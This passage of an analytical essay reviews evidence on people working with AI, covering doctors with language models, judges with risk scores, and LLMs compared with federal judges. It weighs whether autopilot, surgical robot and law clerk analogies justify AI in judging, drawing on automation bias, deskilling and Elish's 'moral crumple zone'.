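| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the combination does worse than the person or the AI, whichever does better alone. If results follow a bell curve, a difference of +0.53 means that the average person with AI outperforms about 70 per cent of people without it. A difference of −0.35 means that the average combination outperforms only about 36 per cent of results from the better of the two alone.

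*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 review, when people were better at a task than the AI, the combination outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One explanation is that people who do a task well are more likely to notice when the AI has done it badly.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 review included a test of the AI alone. Without that test, a comparison can support giving a doctor the tool but not letting her overrule it. The figures also combine accuracy with speed and creative quality, and AI agents did most of the reviewing, with researchers checking 30 papers at each stage. The second comparison is also demanding because the combination has to beat the human or the AI alone, whichever did better in that experiment, sometimes partly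 by luck.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. The MASAI breast screening trial fits that pattern, because the software determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram. But the Vaccaro finding is exploratory, and tasks that are easy to divide may simply suit AI better.

### Doctors with language models

In a randomised trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues reported in 2025, 92 American doctors decided how to manage patients described in written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, so the trial found no sign that the doctors' final decision improved on the model's answers.

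In another 2025 trial, Selin Everett and colleagues had some clinicians, out of 70, see the AI's analysis before forming a view and others give their own diagnosis first. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent and those who diagnosed first scored 82, compared with 75 for clinicians with conventional resources and about 90 for the AI alone. Recording clinicians' own diagnoses first makes it possible to measure the AI's influence, but in this trial it did not produce more accurate diagnoses than showing them the AI's analysis first.

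These results are better than those of an earlier trial that Goh's group published in 2024, which tested 50 doctors on diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, while the model alone scored 92. Many of the doctors had little experience with such models, whereas the researchers had carefully written the instructions for the model's solo test.

Written cases favour the machine, because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. A more realistic study in 2025 covered 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. A language model checked the clinicians' notes during the visit and flagged possible mistakes, but clinicians could ignore its warnings. Doctors who rated a sample of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI, which supplied the model, helped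 to run the study. The study didn't test the model without a clinician, so it doesn't show whether clinicians were right when they ignored a warning.

### Trusting the machine too much and too little

Reviewers are least useful when they agree with the machine's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with classifications that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggested classification was correct. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell to between 20 per cent for the least experienced and 45 per cent for the most experienced.

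Training does not reliably stop doctors from following wrong AI advice. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. One group saw correct advice from a language model in all six cases, and the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Diagnostic accuracy was 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second. A more accurate tool may also make people less careful. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022), recruiters with a good AI assessed CVs less thoroughly and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

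Experts can also trust a machine too little. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave about 180 radiologists chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predicted probabilities and sometimes with the patient's history. The history improved their readings, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. A shadow that misleads the software may also mislead the doctor, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

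Agarwal and his colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these habits, a hospital should usually give each X-ray either to a radiologist or to the software, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the software. No person would then review some patients' X-rays. The conclusion is also about averages, and a hospital would need to know in advance which X-rays the software handles well.

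### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on a machine may lose the skill she needs to check it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as she works.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to assist colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before the change (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent).

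The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to depend on the markers. A fall of six percentage points in three months is large for such experienced doctors, though, and it could have other explanations. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, the centres became busier, and patients examined without AI after the change may have differed from earlier ones. Still, the result matches what Bainbridge described among operators of automated plants. It is also relevant to the trials of doctors using language models. The doctors in those trials learned their work without AI, so the results may overstate how well the next generation will be able to check AI's output.

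### Judges and risk scores

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised field trial of a risk score in judges' decisions. The score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses nine facts about a defendant, such as age and earlier convictions, and comes with a recommendation on bail. Judges saw it in a randomly chosen share of 1,891 cases and followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) and Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that having the PSA did not significantly increase or reduce judges' mistakes.

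Ben-Michael and his colleagues also estimated that if the court had always followed the PSA, it would have made more mistakes than the judges did without the score, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would not have reoffended. So keeping the decision with a judge seems to have made outcomes more accurate in Wisconsin. But the PSA is a simple points system. Kleinberg and colleagues built a more flexible program for New York, and it did better than the judges in their simulations.

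Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. They accepted an algorithm's recommendation about 80 per cent of the time, according to Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*. In their 2023 working paper, Angelova and her colleagues found that about 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

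Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose case reports described aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges more often jailed people with an address in another state, although such an address did little to predict whether they would offend or miss court. The file contained useful facts that the algorithm lacked, but most judges relied on the wrong ones. These details are uncertain because there were only 62 judges. To use the finding, a court would still have to identify which of its judges belonged to the successful tenth and give discretion only to them.

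Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied sentencing in Virginia, where courts use a score to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also paid less attention to the score over time. The researchers estimated that following every recommendation would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but slightly increased reoffending.

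Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from these studies that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that judges do not seem to rely on them too much. That should reassure people who fear that judges simply follow the scores. The studies did not test AI summaries and drafts, so they provide little evidence about how those affect judges.

### Advice only when it helps

The design of the advice can matter as much as its quality. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 people recruited online to estimate how likely defendants were to break the terms of their release. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew every outcome. They scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared error, so an estimate of 30 per cent for a defendant who kept to the terms scored 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

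| When participants saw the program's estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| Always, after giving their own | 0.770 |
| When a second program expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Only when it was in fact closer to the truth | 0.825 |

The program alone scored about 0.80. Participants who always saw its estimate could have scored the same by copying it, but they scored lower. The last row is an upper limit, because nobody can know in advance when the program's estimate will be closer. With perfectly timed advice, participants scored higher than the program, which shows that their own estimates contained useful information.

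The scores also show that all these forecasts were weak. About 30 per cent of defendants in the full dataset broke their terms. If the test cases were similar, someone who answered "30 per cent" every time without reading the cases would have scored about 0.79, better than the participants who always had advice and barely worse than the program.

Compared with constant advice, the second program cut false alarms from 38 to 23 per cent of the people who kept to their terms. But the participants, who were not judges, missed 51 per cent of those who broke their terms, up from 42 per cent. Whether a court should prefer that result depends on how it weighs detaining someone needlessly against releasing someone who breaks the terms.

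### When a judge's "error" is a different aim

Most of these studies count a judge as wrong if she releases someone who is later arrested or misses court. The tool predicts those outcomes, but a judge may have other aims. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges were systematically lenient towards young offenders, who are more likely than older ones to reoffend. Suppose a judge spares a 19-year-old prison because she considers him less to blame than a 40-year-old, and he steals again. A study that judges decisions by reoffending would count hers as a mistake, although she may have agreed with the forecast and accepted the risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

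The bail studies answer part of this objection. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law limits what judges may consider, and their simulated gains remained when they allowed for the possibility that judges also cared about a defendant's job or marriage. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) used the same data but made weaker assumptions about what judges value. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing their decisions where those mistakes occurred would have improved outcomes. Replacing every human decision would have improved them only under some ways of weighing the possible errors.

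Even in bail cases, people dispute what the studies should count. Hasday collects the main complaints, including that arrests are an unreliable measure of crime and that a defendant who misses court because his child is ill has not fled. Some critics also want bail decisions to reduce racial disparities, which counts of missed court dates and arrests don't measure. At sentencing, where punishment and deterrence also matter, the studies are hardly an answer to the objection.

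But differing aims do not justify every override of a risk score. A judge who jails a man because he lives across the state line is usually making a prediction, and the data can show that the prediction is poor. Differing aims also do not explain why the same judge treats similar defendants differently from one week to the next. If judges recorded their aims when they departed from a score, researchers could distinguish deliberate leniency towards young defendants from bad forecasting.

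### Language models compared with federal judges

Unlike risk scores, which make one narrow forecast, language models can write a whole ruling. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. Law students had behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried instructing the model to rule more like the judges but could not get it to do so.

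This experiment measured what influenced each decision-maker, and it had no correct answer to check their decisions against. The model can be called more accurate only if one assumes that precedent should have decided the case.

Their second experiment did count errors, in a dispute where the court had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on an April 2026 lecture by Posner, the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. The researchers defined an error as a departure from the law. They acknowledged that this may be unfair to judges where the law sets a flexible standard, because a judge may be using the discretion it gives her.

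Posner doubts that the models' consistency makes them better judges. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked his audience. He argues that models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for a ruling and may leave out the judge's actual reasons. He may be right, but that doesn't show that the judges' departures improved their rulings. Sympathy helped if it alerted them to something the law ought to consider, but if they were responding only to how likeable the defendant seemed, an equally guilty but less likeable defendant would have good reason to prefer the model.

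The models' consistency also has limits. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested how language models interpret legal texts and found that changing the format of a question could lead to very different conclusions. The models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with human judgements. Newer models may be more consistent, but a perfect record on one dispute does not show that a model would rule the same way if the losing lawyer had worded the question.

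Sentencing studies need a different benchmark, because nobody knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average of the judges' sentences. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the researchers suggest that well-instructed models can therefore be more accurate.

A model can be closer than individual judges to their average sentence without being more accurate. Suppose three judges impose 12, 24 and 36 months, an average of 24, and a model suggests 26. The model is two months from that average, and the judges are eight months from it on average. But if the right sentence is 12 months, the model is wrong by 14 months and the judges by an average of 12. Being close to the average shows that a model is consistent with judges as a group, which has value when similar offenders get very different sentences,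 but it cannot show that the group is right.

### Hasday's proposal

Michael Hasday, an American law professor, starts with baseball, where calls can be checked against a correct answer. An umpire calls a pitch a strike or a ball depending on whether it passes through a zone above home plate. Human umpires get about 8 per cent of these calls wrong, and even people who want to keep them concede that automated tracking is more accurate. Under a system first tested in the minor leagues, the umpire makes the call and each team can appeal a few calls to the machine. Only failed appeals count against a team's limit, so teams have a reason to challenge only clear mistakes. Hasday suggests that courts could try something similar. The losing party could appeal to a machine, but would pay a penalty if the machine reached the same decision as the judge. The machine would make the final decision in appealed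 cases.

Courts have no tracking system to check decisions against, so Hasday proposes using review by a higher court. A court would randomly assign cases to human and machine judges at the same level, and human judges on a higher court would review the decisions. The machine would count as more accurate if the higher court agreed with it more often than with the human judges. Hasday argues that legal systems already treat the higher court's answer as the correct one.

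Hasday's example is the US Board of Immigration Appeals, which then had 23 judges and received almost 30,000 appeals a year, or about five per judge every working day. The board works from written records, so the machine would not have to assess witnesses in person. In 2005 a federal appeals court said its panels had reversed the board in whole or in part in 40 per cent of the cases they had decided over the past year. But people who appeal to the federal courts may have unusual cases, so those reversals may not show how accurate the board is overall. Hasday would prefer to promote some board members to a new reviewing court, which would check a random sample of decisions by humans and machines. Some human judges would stay on the board permanently so that the comparison could continue.

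Random assignment makes this a much fairer test than comparing a model with the average sentence. The reviewers should also not know which decisions came from a machine, since they might judge those more harshly or simply trust them. They should decide each case afresh, because an appeal court that defers to the lower judge's findings may uphold a ruling it would not have made, and its agreement is then weak evidence of accuracy.

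Higher judges can be wrong too, which is a more serious problem for the test. Hasday quotes Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote of the Supreme Court in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final". Finality explains why lower courts must obey higher ones, but it isn't evidence that higher courts are right more often. If the reviewing judges wrongly distrusted asylum seekers from one country, a program that copied their bias would get a better score. The test measures how well a program applies the law as senior judges understand it. For routine appeals, that may be most of what a litigant can ask of a lower court.

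Hasday's other method does not require a higher court. A program would predict how each judge in a district would rule on a motion and then issue the ruling that most of them would give. He relies on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority in a group of three judges is right 78 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 11 is right about 92 per cent of the time.

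The theorem applies only if the judges' mistakes are unrelated. Hasday considers the judges independent because each decides alone, but judges who studied the same textbooks and follow the same precedents will often make the same mistake. If all 11 always erred in the same cases, the majority would be right 70 per cent of the time, as often as any one of them. The program's predictions about each judge would add further errors.

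## Do the autopilot and surgical analogies hold for judges?

Some people compare judges with pilots and surgeons to show that a judge can use AI and still decide her own cases, while others do so to show that a machine could decide them for her. These arguments belong at opposite ends of a spectrum described by the Supreme Court of Victoria, which runs from tools that support a judge to machines that replace her. If a surgeon stays in control of his robot, that supports trusting him with it but doesn't justify letting the robot operate alone.

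### The reassuring argument

1. A pilot who uses an autopilot, or a surgeon who uses a robot, remains in command.
2. They remain in command because they choose the goal, watch the machine and can override it.
3. A judge who uses AI also chooses the goal, watches the machine and can override it.
4. Therefore a judge who uses AI remains in command.

The ethicist Peter Collins made the medical comparison in 2025, at a debate in Sydney about an imaginary AI sentencing decision. If he were a doctor, he said, he would use AI to improve care but "always leave the decision making to the doctor and the nurses", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Can or Should AI Judges Deliver Justice?*

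Courts give similar assurances. Some judges in Los Angeles use the program Learned Hand to draft tentative rulings, and officials say that judges must review and edit the drafts. The presiding judge promised that the program "will not replace, or in any way compromise" the independence of judicial decisions, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. The promise depends on premise 3, because a judge who merely signs the drafts is not in command of them.

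### The expansive argument

1. Machines fly aircraft and carry out parts of operations better than people do, and people accept this.
2. They are right to accept it, because the result matters and not who or what produces it.
3. Some rulings are better than others, and a machine may come to make better ones than a judge.
4. Therefore people should accept a machine as their judge if its rulings are better.

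The American law professor Andrew Keane Woods makes a similar argument about roads, hospitals and courts in *Robophobia*. He thinks people tolerate great risks from other people but almost none from machines. He argues that the question is whether a program, even a flawed one, does better than the current method. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, also warns lawyers against "illogically holding AI to a different standard", though he would not impose a machine's ruling on anyone who objects.

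In *Chief Justice Robots*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh asks what it should take for people to accept AI judges. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, describes his answer as a test in which expert lawyers read opinions by judges and by a program. If the program's opinions persuade them at least as well, Volokh does not mind how it produced them. Richard Susskind, who writes about the future of courts, calls it the "AI fallacy" to assume that a machine must work the way a person does. Autopilots support his point, since they hold an altitude by calculation, without any feel for flying, and passengers do not object.

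Premise 1 is weaker than it looks, and Woods himself provides some of the evidence against it. He cites a 2018 survey of more than 2,000 patients in which only 36 per cent would consent to robot-assisted surgery, and he reports that more than three in four American drivers would be scared to travel in a self-driving car. Woods regards this reluctance as a bias, so he can reply that people ought to accept the machines even if many do not. But then the argument no longer starts from something everyone already accepts, and it depends entirely on premise 2.

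Surgery also has few examples of machines replacing people. Robot-assisted surgery is routine, but a machine that operates alone is still a dream, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Surgery and the limits of the robotic ideal*. So the patients in the survey were mostly asked about surgeons using better instruments.

The claim that a machine does better than a person also needs a fair comparison. Woods quotes Tesla's figure of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driving software on, against one per 492,000 miles for American cars in general. But drivers use the software mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer, and they are supposed to supervise it. A court would make the same mistake if it compared a program's error rate on parking fines with a judge's in fraud trials.

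Attitudes to AI judges may change. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. But these experiments measure what people think is fair, while the expansive argument is about what they should accept.

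### Testing both arguments

The table compares an autopilot in cruise and a bone-cutting robot with a program that decides a case or recommends how to decide it.

| Question | Autopilot | Bone-cutting robot | Program that decides or recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do those affected agree on the goal beforehand? | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| Do errors show quickly? | Usually | Often | Often never |
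| Did the person affected consent? | Yes, by boarding | Yes | The defendant usually did not |
| Does the human in charge share the risk? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the machine carry out a choice or make it? | Carries it out | Carries it out | Makes or proposes it |
| Is there time to reflect? | Sometimes only seconds | Yes, before the operation | Usually |
| Does one side lose when the other wins? | No | No | Yes |

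The difference that most damages the reassuring argument is who makes the choice. A captain gives the autopilot an altitude, and a surgeon gives the robot a plan he has approved. A judge who asks for a recommendation gives the program a case file and gets back an outcome. Even if her goal was a ruling according to law, every judge has that goal, and it doesn't specify who should win. The equivalent in aviation would be a computer that chose the passengers' destination. Premise 3 is therefore true for a judge who uses AI to transcribe a hearing but doubtful for one who asks it how to rule.

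Opposing parties are a bigger problem for the expansive argument. Suppose a tenant owes rent and knows it. He has a 2 per cent chance of winning before an accurate program and a 15 per cent chance before an erratic judge. He has a good reason to prefer the judge, while his landlord would choose the program. No passenger has a reason to prefer the worse pilot. Courts cannot count on both parties wanting the more accurate decision-maker, so if a machine is to judge people who have not agreed to it, a legislature has to make that choice for them.

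Hidden errors weaken both arguments. A pilot can see on her instruments that she has drifted off course, but nothing prompts a judge to override a program that wrongly rates a witness as credible. Because these errors are hidden, researchers also have trouble finding out whether the program judges better than she does. John Roberts, the US chief justice, made a related point about tennis, where cameras have replaced many line judges. He wrote that the ball either hits the line or doesn't, while legal decisions often involve "gray areas". The Nation (2024) is suspicious of professionals who welcome automation in other people's jobs but rule it out in their own. That is fair, especially as Roberts told senators in 2005 that judges are like baseball umpires. Still, a good enough camera can check a line call, and there is no such check for most disputed rulings.

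Volokh's test replaces the missing check with experts' views on whether an opinion is persuasive. Regulators do not certify autopilots this way. Persuasiveness is a poor substitute because a well-written opinion can persuade lawyers of the wrong result, particularly if it leaves out an awkward document they have not read.

Consent separates courts from aviation and medicine. Passengers choose to board and patients choose to have the operation. A claimant chooses to sue, but the defendant is in court because someone else brought the case. Tasioulas begins with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One prescribes to slaves without explanation, and the other treats free people, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Plato's characters think the doctor who explains is far better. Comparing judging with good medicine therefore involves consent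 as well as skill.

The reassuring argument also has a consent problem. A surgeon has to disclose any material risk that a surgical robot adds, but the guidance for English judges says they do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. So a litigant may never learn that the judge read an AI summary instead of the whole file.

Pilots would die in the same crash as their passengers, which gives them a reason to check the autopilot. Surgeons do not share their patients' risk, and patients trust them anyway, so shared risk cannot be essential to trust. A surgeon still has a reason to check a surgical robot, because carelessness can lead to a lawsuit or the loss of his licence. A judge normally cannot be sued over a ruling, and a reversal on appeal does her little harm. Her reasons for checking are mostly professional pride and conscience, which are weakest at the end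 of a long list of cases.

Judges usually have more time than pilots in an emergency, which supports the reassuring argument and weakens the expansive one. A fighter aircraft pulls up by itself because its pilot may have only a second left to react. Courts seldom face such emergencies, so they cannot justify letting a machine act alone on those grounds. A judge can take a day to check a draft if her workload allows it. If she has only half an hour for a 300-page file, she can read a tenth of it at a minute a page. Vos also sees difficulty in separating assistance from decision, because AI can produce its help much faster than a judge can check it.

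### Where the comparison holds

Both arguments work well when somebody with authority has already made the choice and the program only has to apply it. Suppose a judge orders a tenant to pay €900 plus interest at 5 per cent a year, and he pays 146 days late. The interest is

900 × 0.05 × 146 / 365 = €18.

The program calculates the amount from a rate set by law and a starting date set by the judge. Anyone can check the arithmetic in seconds, and the landlord and the tenant would get the same answer. The program is doing what an autopilot does, and making the judge do the calculation instead would help nobody.

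Similarly, a program can calculate a 14-day deadline from the date on a court order more reliably than a tired clerk. But if the court lost the envelope, counting the days does not show whether the tenant's letter reached the court on Friday or Monday.

Standard injury awards, which Vos considers largely mechanical, partly fit the comparison. Once a judge has found how long an injury lasted, a program can look up the award in a table. His other example, the valuation of shares, can require a judgment as well as a calculation. A 20 per cent stake in a company worth £1 million is proportionally worth £200,000, but a minority shareholder cannot control the company, so a buyer might want a 30 per cent discount, which would reduce the value to £140,000. A program can calculate both figures, but someone still has to decide whether the discount is fair to a shareholder whom the majority has forced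 out.

Traffic tickets may also be suitable if the driver agrees. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat, who was about to contest a ticket in court, writes that he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a machine. He suggests testing AI rulings in minor cases where all parties consent and can appeal to a human judge. The stakes in these cases are low and the parties' agreement removes much of the difficulty with consent, but a driver who disputes what the police officer saw still needs someone to decide whom to believe.

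### Where it breaks

The autopilot comparison fails for witness credibility because the program has no reliable measurement to work from. An autopilot gets its altitude from an instrument that engineers have tested against known heights. A program that decides whether a witness is lying has only his words and manner, and its accuracy remains unknown after Paar's objections and the replies to them. The safety record of autopilots is therefore no evidence about whether the program or a judge assesses credibility better. The failure of the comparison doesn't prove that the judge is better either, because her accuracy is also unknown.

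The analogies fail for sentencing for a different reason. The legal theorist Vincent Chiao argues that courts should compare sentencing programs with the present system rather than an unachieved ideal, which is close to what Woods says about machines in general. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* replies that nobody can call a change an improvement without knowing which ideal it is meant to approach. A program that gives young burglars longer sentences may improve sentencing if the aim is to prevent burglaries, but make it worse if the aim is to punish people in proportion to their blame. A surgeon and patient can agree on their aim before the operation, but the public has argued about the purpose of punishment for centuries.

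The comparison also fails for new legal questions, because a ruling can change the law for later cases. Later courts may follow it for decades, whereas one landing doesn't alter the physics of the next. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios for *Can judging be automated?* that an algorithm could have produced *Dred Scott* or *Korematsu*, in which the US Supreme Court denied citizenship to Black Americans and upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. He said the algorithm would not know decades later that it had misjudged.

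Human judges made both of those decisions, and the Supreme Court did not disown *Korematsu* until 2018, so human judgement does not guarantee that courts will correct their mistakes promptly. Still, people who thought the rulings were wrong could put new arguments to new judges, who could change their minds. Volokh accepts that human judges may have to step in when a case calls for developing the law. But a court would first have to recognise such a case, which can look like a small claim, as the case of the snail in the ginger beer did.

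### Aviation is less reassuring than it sounds

Premise 1 of the reassuring argument is partly wrong about pilots, because they do not always make the final decision. The stall protection on an Airbus can override the pilot, and airline crews must follow a collision warning even when it conflicts with a controller's order. Engineers and regulators made these exceptions because they had reason to think the machine would do better.

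Even when pilots have the final decision, they may not be ready to make it. The crew of Air France 447 had control of an aircraft whose behavior they did not understand. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases. She also points out that, under regulators' certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. If the pilot then fails, the official record attributes the failure to human error and shows that the autopilot worked correctly.

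Even if a judge using AI were exactly like a pilot using an autopilot, the similarity alone would offer little reassurance, because flying is safe for many other reasons. Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators and have to pass regular tests. A second pilot checks the first, and after a crash independent investigators publish what went wrong so that manufacturers and airlines can change their designs and training. Appeals correct some wrong court decisions, but appeal courts do not usually investigate why a judge missed an error in an AI's draft, and judges do not have to pass a test on spotting planted errors. Courts that cite aviation's safety as a reason to trust judges using AI should also adopt practices like these.

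### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its reputation, at the expense of the nearest operator.

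One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. But the managers had known for weeks about the clogged equipment that started the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that much of the public account looked no further than those mistakes.

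She finds the same pattern after the Uber crash in Arizona. According to the investigators' preliminary report, the software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. Yet soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company. She deserved some of the blame, because she was watching her phone when her job was to watch the road. But Uber gave her a task that people do badly and removed a safeguard that might have compensated for her inattention.

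Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and journalists and plaintiffs mostly blamed the software and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the operators could not see the malfunction and because the story became public only after months of inquiry had identified its cause. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a dramatic accident, when reporters need an explanation and the operator is the most visible person. She writes about public blame and leaves legal liability aside.

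Judges could be blamed for AI errors over which they had limited control. The English judiciary holds each judge fully accountable for the AI output she uses. Suppose a ministry buys a program that summarises files, never tests it on handwritten letters, and raises each judge's caseload because the program saves time. A summary then omits the letter that proves a tenant paid his rent. The judge would be blamed because she signed the judgment, although the officials had more control over the error.

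Holding the judge accountable is still useful because it gives her a reason to check the AI's output, but it works only if she also has the time and information to do so. At the Sydney debate, Matt McMillan, a partner at a law firm, proposed that courts certify their AI tools and audit them regularly so that investigators could trace a mistake to its source. Courts would also need to record who chose the tool and how much time the judge had for each case. Without those records, investigators might find a fault in the software but not learn why nobody caught it.

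Elish's conditions suggest that judges will take the blame mainly for errors that are easy to see. A judgment that cites an invented case will soon be in the newspapers. An omitted letter may never come to light, in which case the tenant pays his rent twice and neither the judge nor the ministry suffers for it.

### Landing safely with a human or dying with a machine

In *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?*, Mazurowski (2021) reports that a colleague asked a lecture audience whether they would rather land safely with a human pilot or die in an aircraft controlled by AI. The colleague had been talking about the landing on the Hudson River and argued that a program could not have made the necessary "judgment call".

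If passengers were asked to choose between landing safely with the machine and dying with a human pilot, everyone would choose the machine. That answer would show only that people prefer living to dying, because the question assigns the safe landing to one pilot in advance. A real passenger has to choose before anyone knows the outcome. If human crews had one fatal crash in five million flights and automatic aircraft had one in ten million, she might choose either, but her choice would show how much risk she would accept to have a human pilot.

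Mazurowski calls the question ill-posed and thinks the example backfires. The crew needed 35 seconds to assess the situation, and by then they had almost no chance of reaching an airport. He writes that a good program could have decided in under a second and, based on simulations, would have had about a 50 per cent chance of landing at an airport.

His reply proves less than he suggests. If the attempt had failed, the aircraft would have come down in one of the most crowded cities in America. If a river landing had an 80 per cent chance of success, it was the better choice even in the first second. Nobody knows the true chance, and it can't be inferred from the survival of all 155 people, since a risky decision can turn out well. Mazurowski himself says we should judge a decision by its overall chance of success. The aircraft's software was also preventing a stall as Sullenberger pulled back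 on the stick, so the landing was not a human victory over a machine.

To find out whether people value a human decision in court for its own sake, one would also have to offer them the same ruling from a judge and from a program. Almost anyone would choose a fair ruling from a judge over an unfair one from a program, but that choice could simply reflect a preference for fairness.

### Law clerks and satnavs

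Some people in the legal profession prefer comparisons from their own field. In *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, McCormack (2026) compares AI with law clerks, the young lawyers who help American judges. She is a former chief justice of Michigan and used to run the American Arbitration Association, which offers the AI arbitrator for construction disputes. She argues that clerks have drafted memos and tentative rulings for over a century and judges review, revise and sign them, so any objection to drafts by AI applies equally to drafts by clerks. She writes that "the judge remains the decision-maker", and Kairós uses almost the same words about pilots.

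A clerk is a better comparison than an autopilot because a clerk and the program both produce a draft with reasons. The use of clerks' drafts shows that a judge can sign words she did not write and still decide the case. But the history of the practice is less reassuring than McCormack's claim that nobody has ever called it an abdication. In 2007 it came out that a Louisiana appeal court had for more than a decade let a staff lawyer prepare rejections of prisoners' petitions that the assigned judges had not read. Learned Hand can handle requests for post-conviction relief, which also come from people challenging their convictions or sentences.

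A judge can review a clerk's draft better than a program's mainly because she has worked with the clerk for months and knows where he tends to go wrong. She can also ask him why he left out a witness, and he can remember reading the statement and thinking it unimportant. A program can give a reason too, but the reason may not describe how it produced the draft. This second difference is smaller than it seems, because people are also poor at explaining their own decisions. Mazurowski gives the example of someone who recognises a handwritten 2 and, when pressed, makes up a story about how he did it.

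Scale makes a larger difference. A judge has time to check the three rulings a clerk drafts in a week, but may not have time to check the 100 a program can draft overnight. Different clerks also make different mistakes. If every court in a state uses one program and it misreads a statute, every judge applying that statute gets a draft with the same error, and the appeal judges may too.

McCormack's strongest point is about the courts as they are, where a single mother's motion has waited 14 months because the judge has no time to read it. If an AI draft lets the judge decide the motion this week after an hour's careful reading, the mother is better off, even if a judge with unlimited time would have done better. But a judge with a long backlog is also under the most pressure to sign the draft after five minutes.

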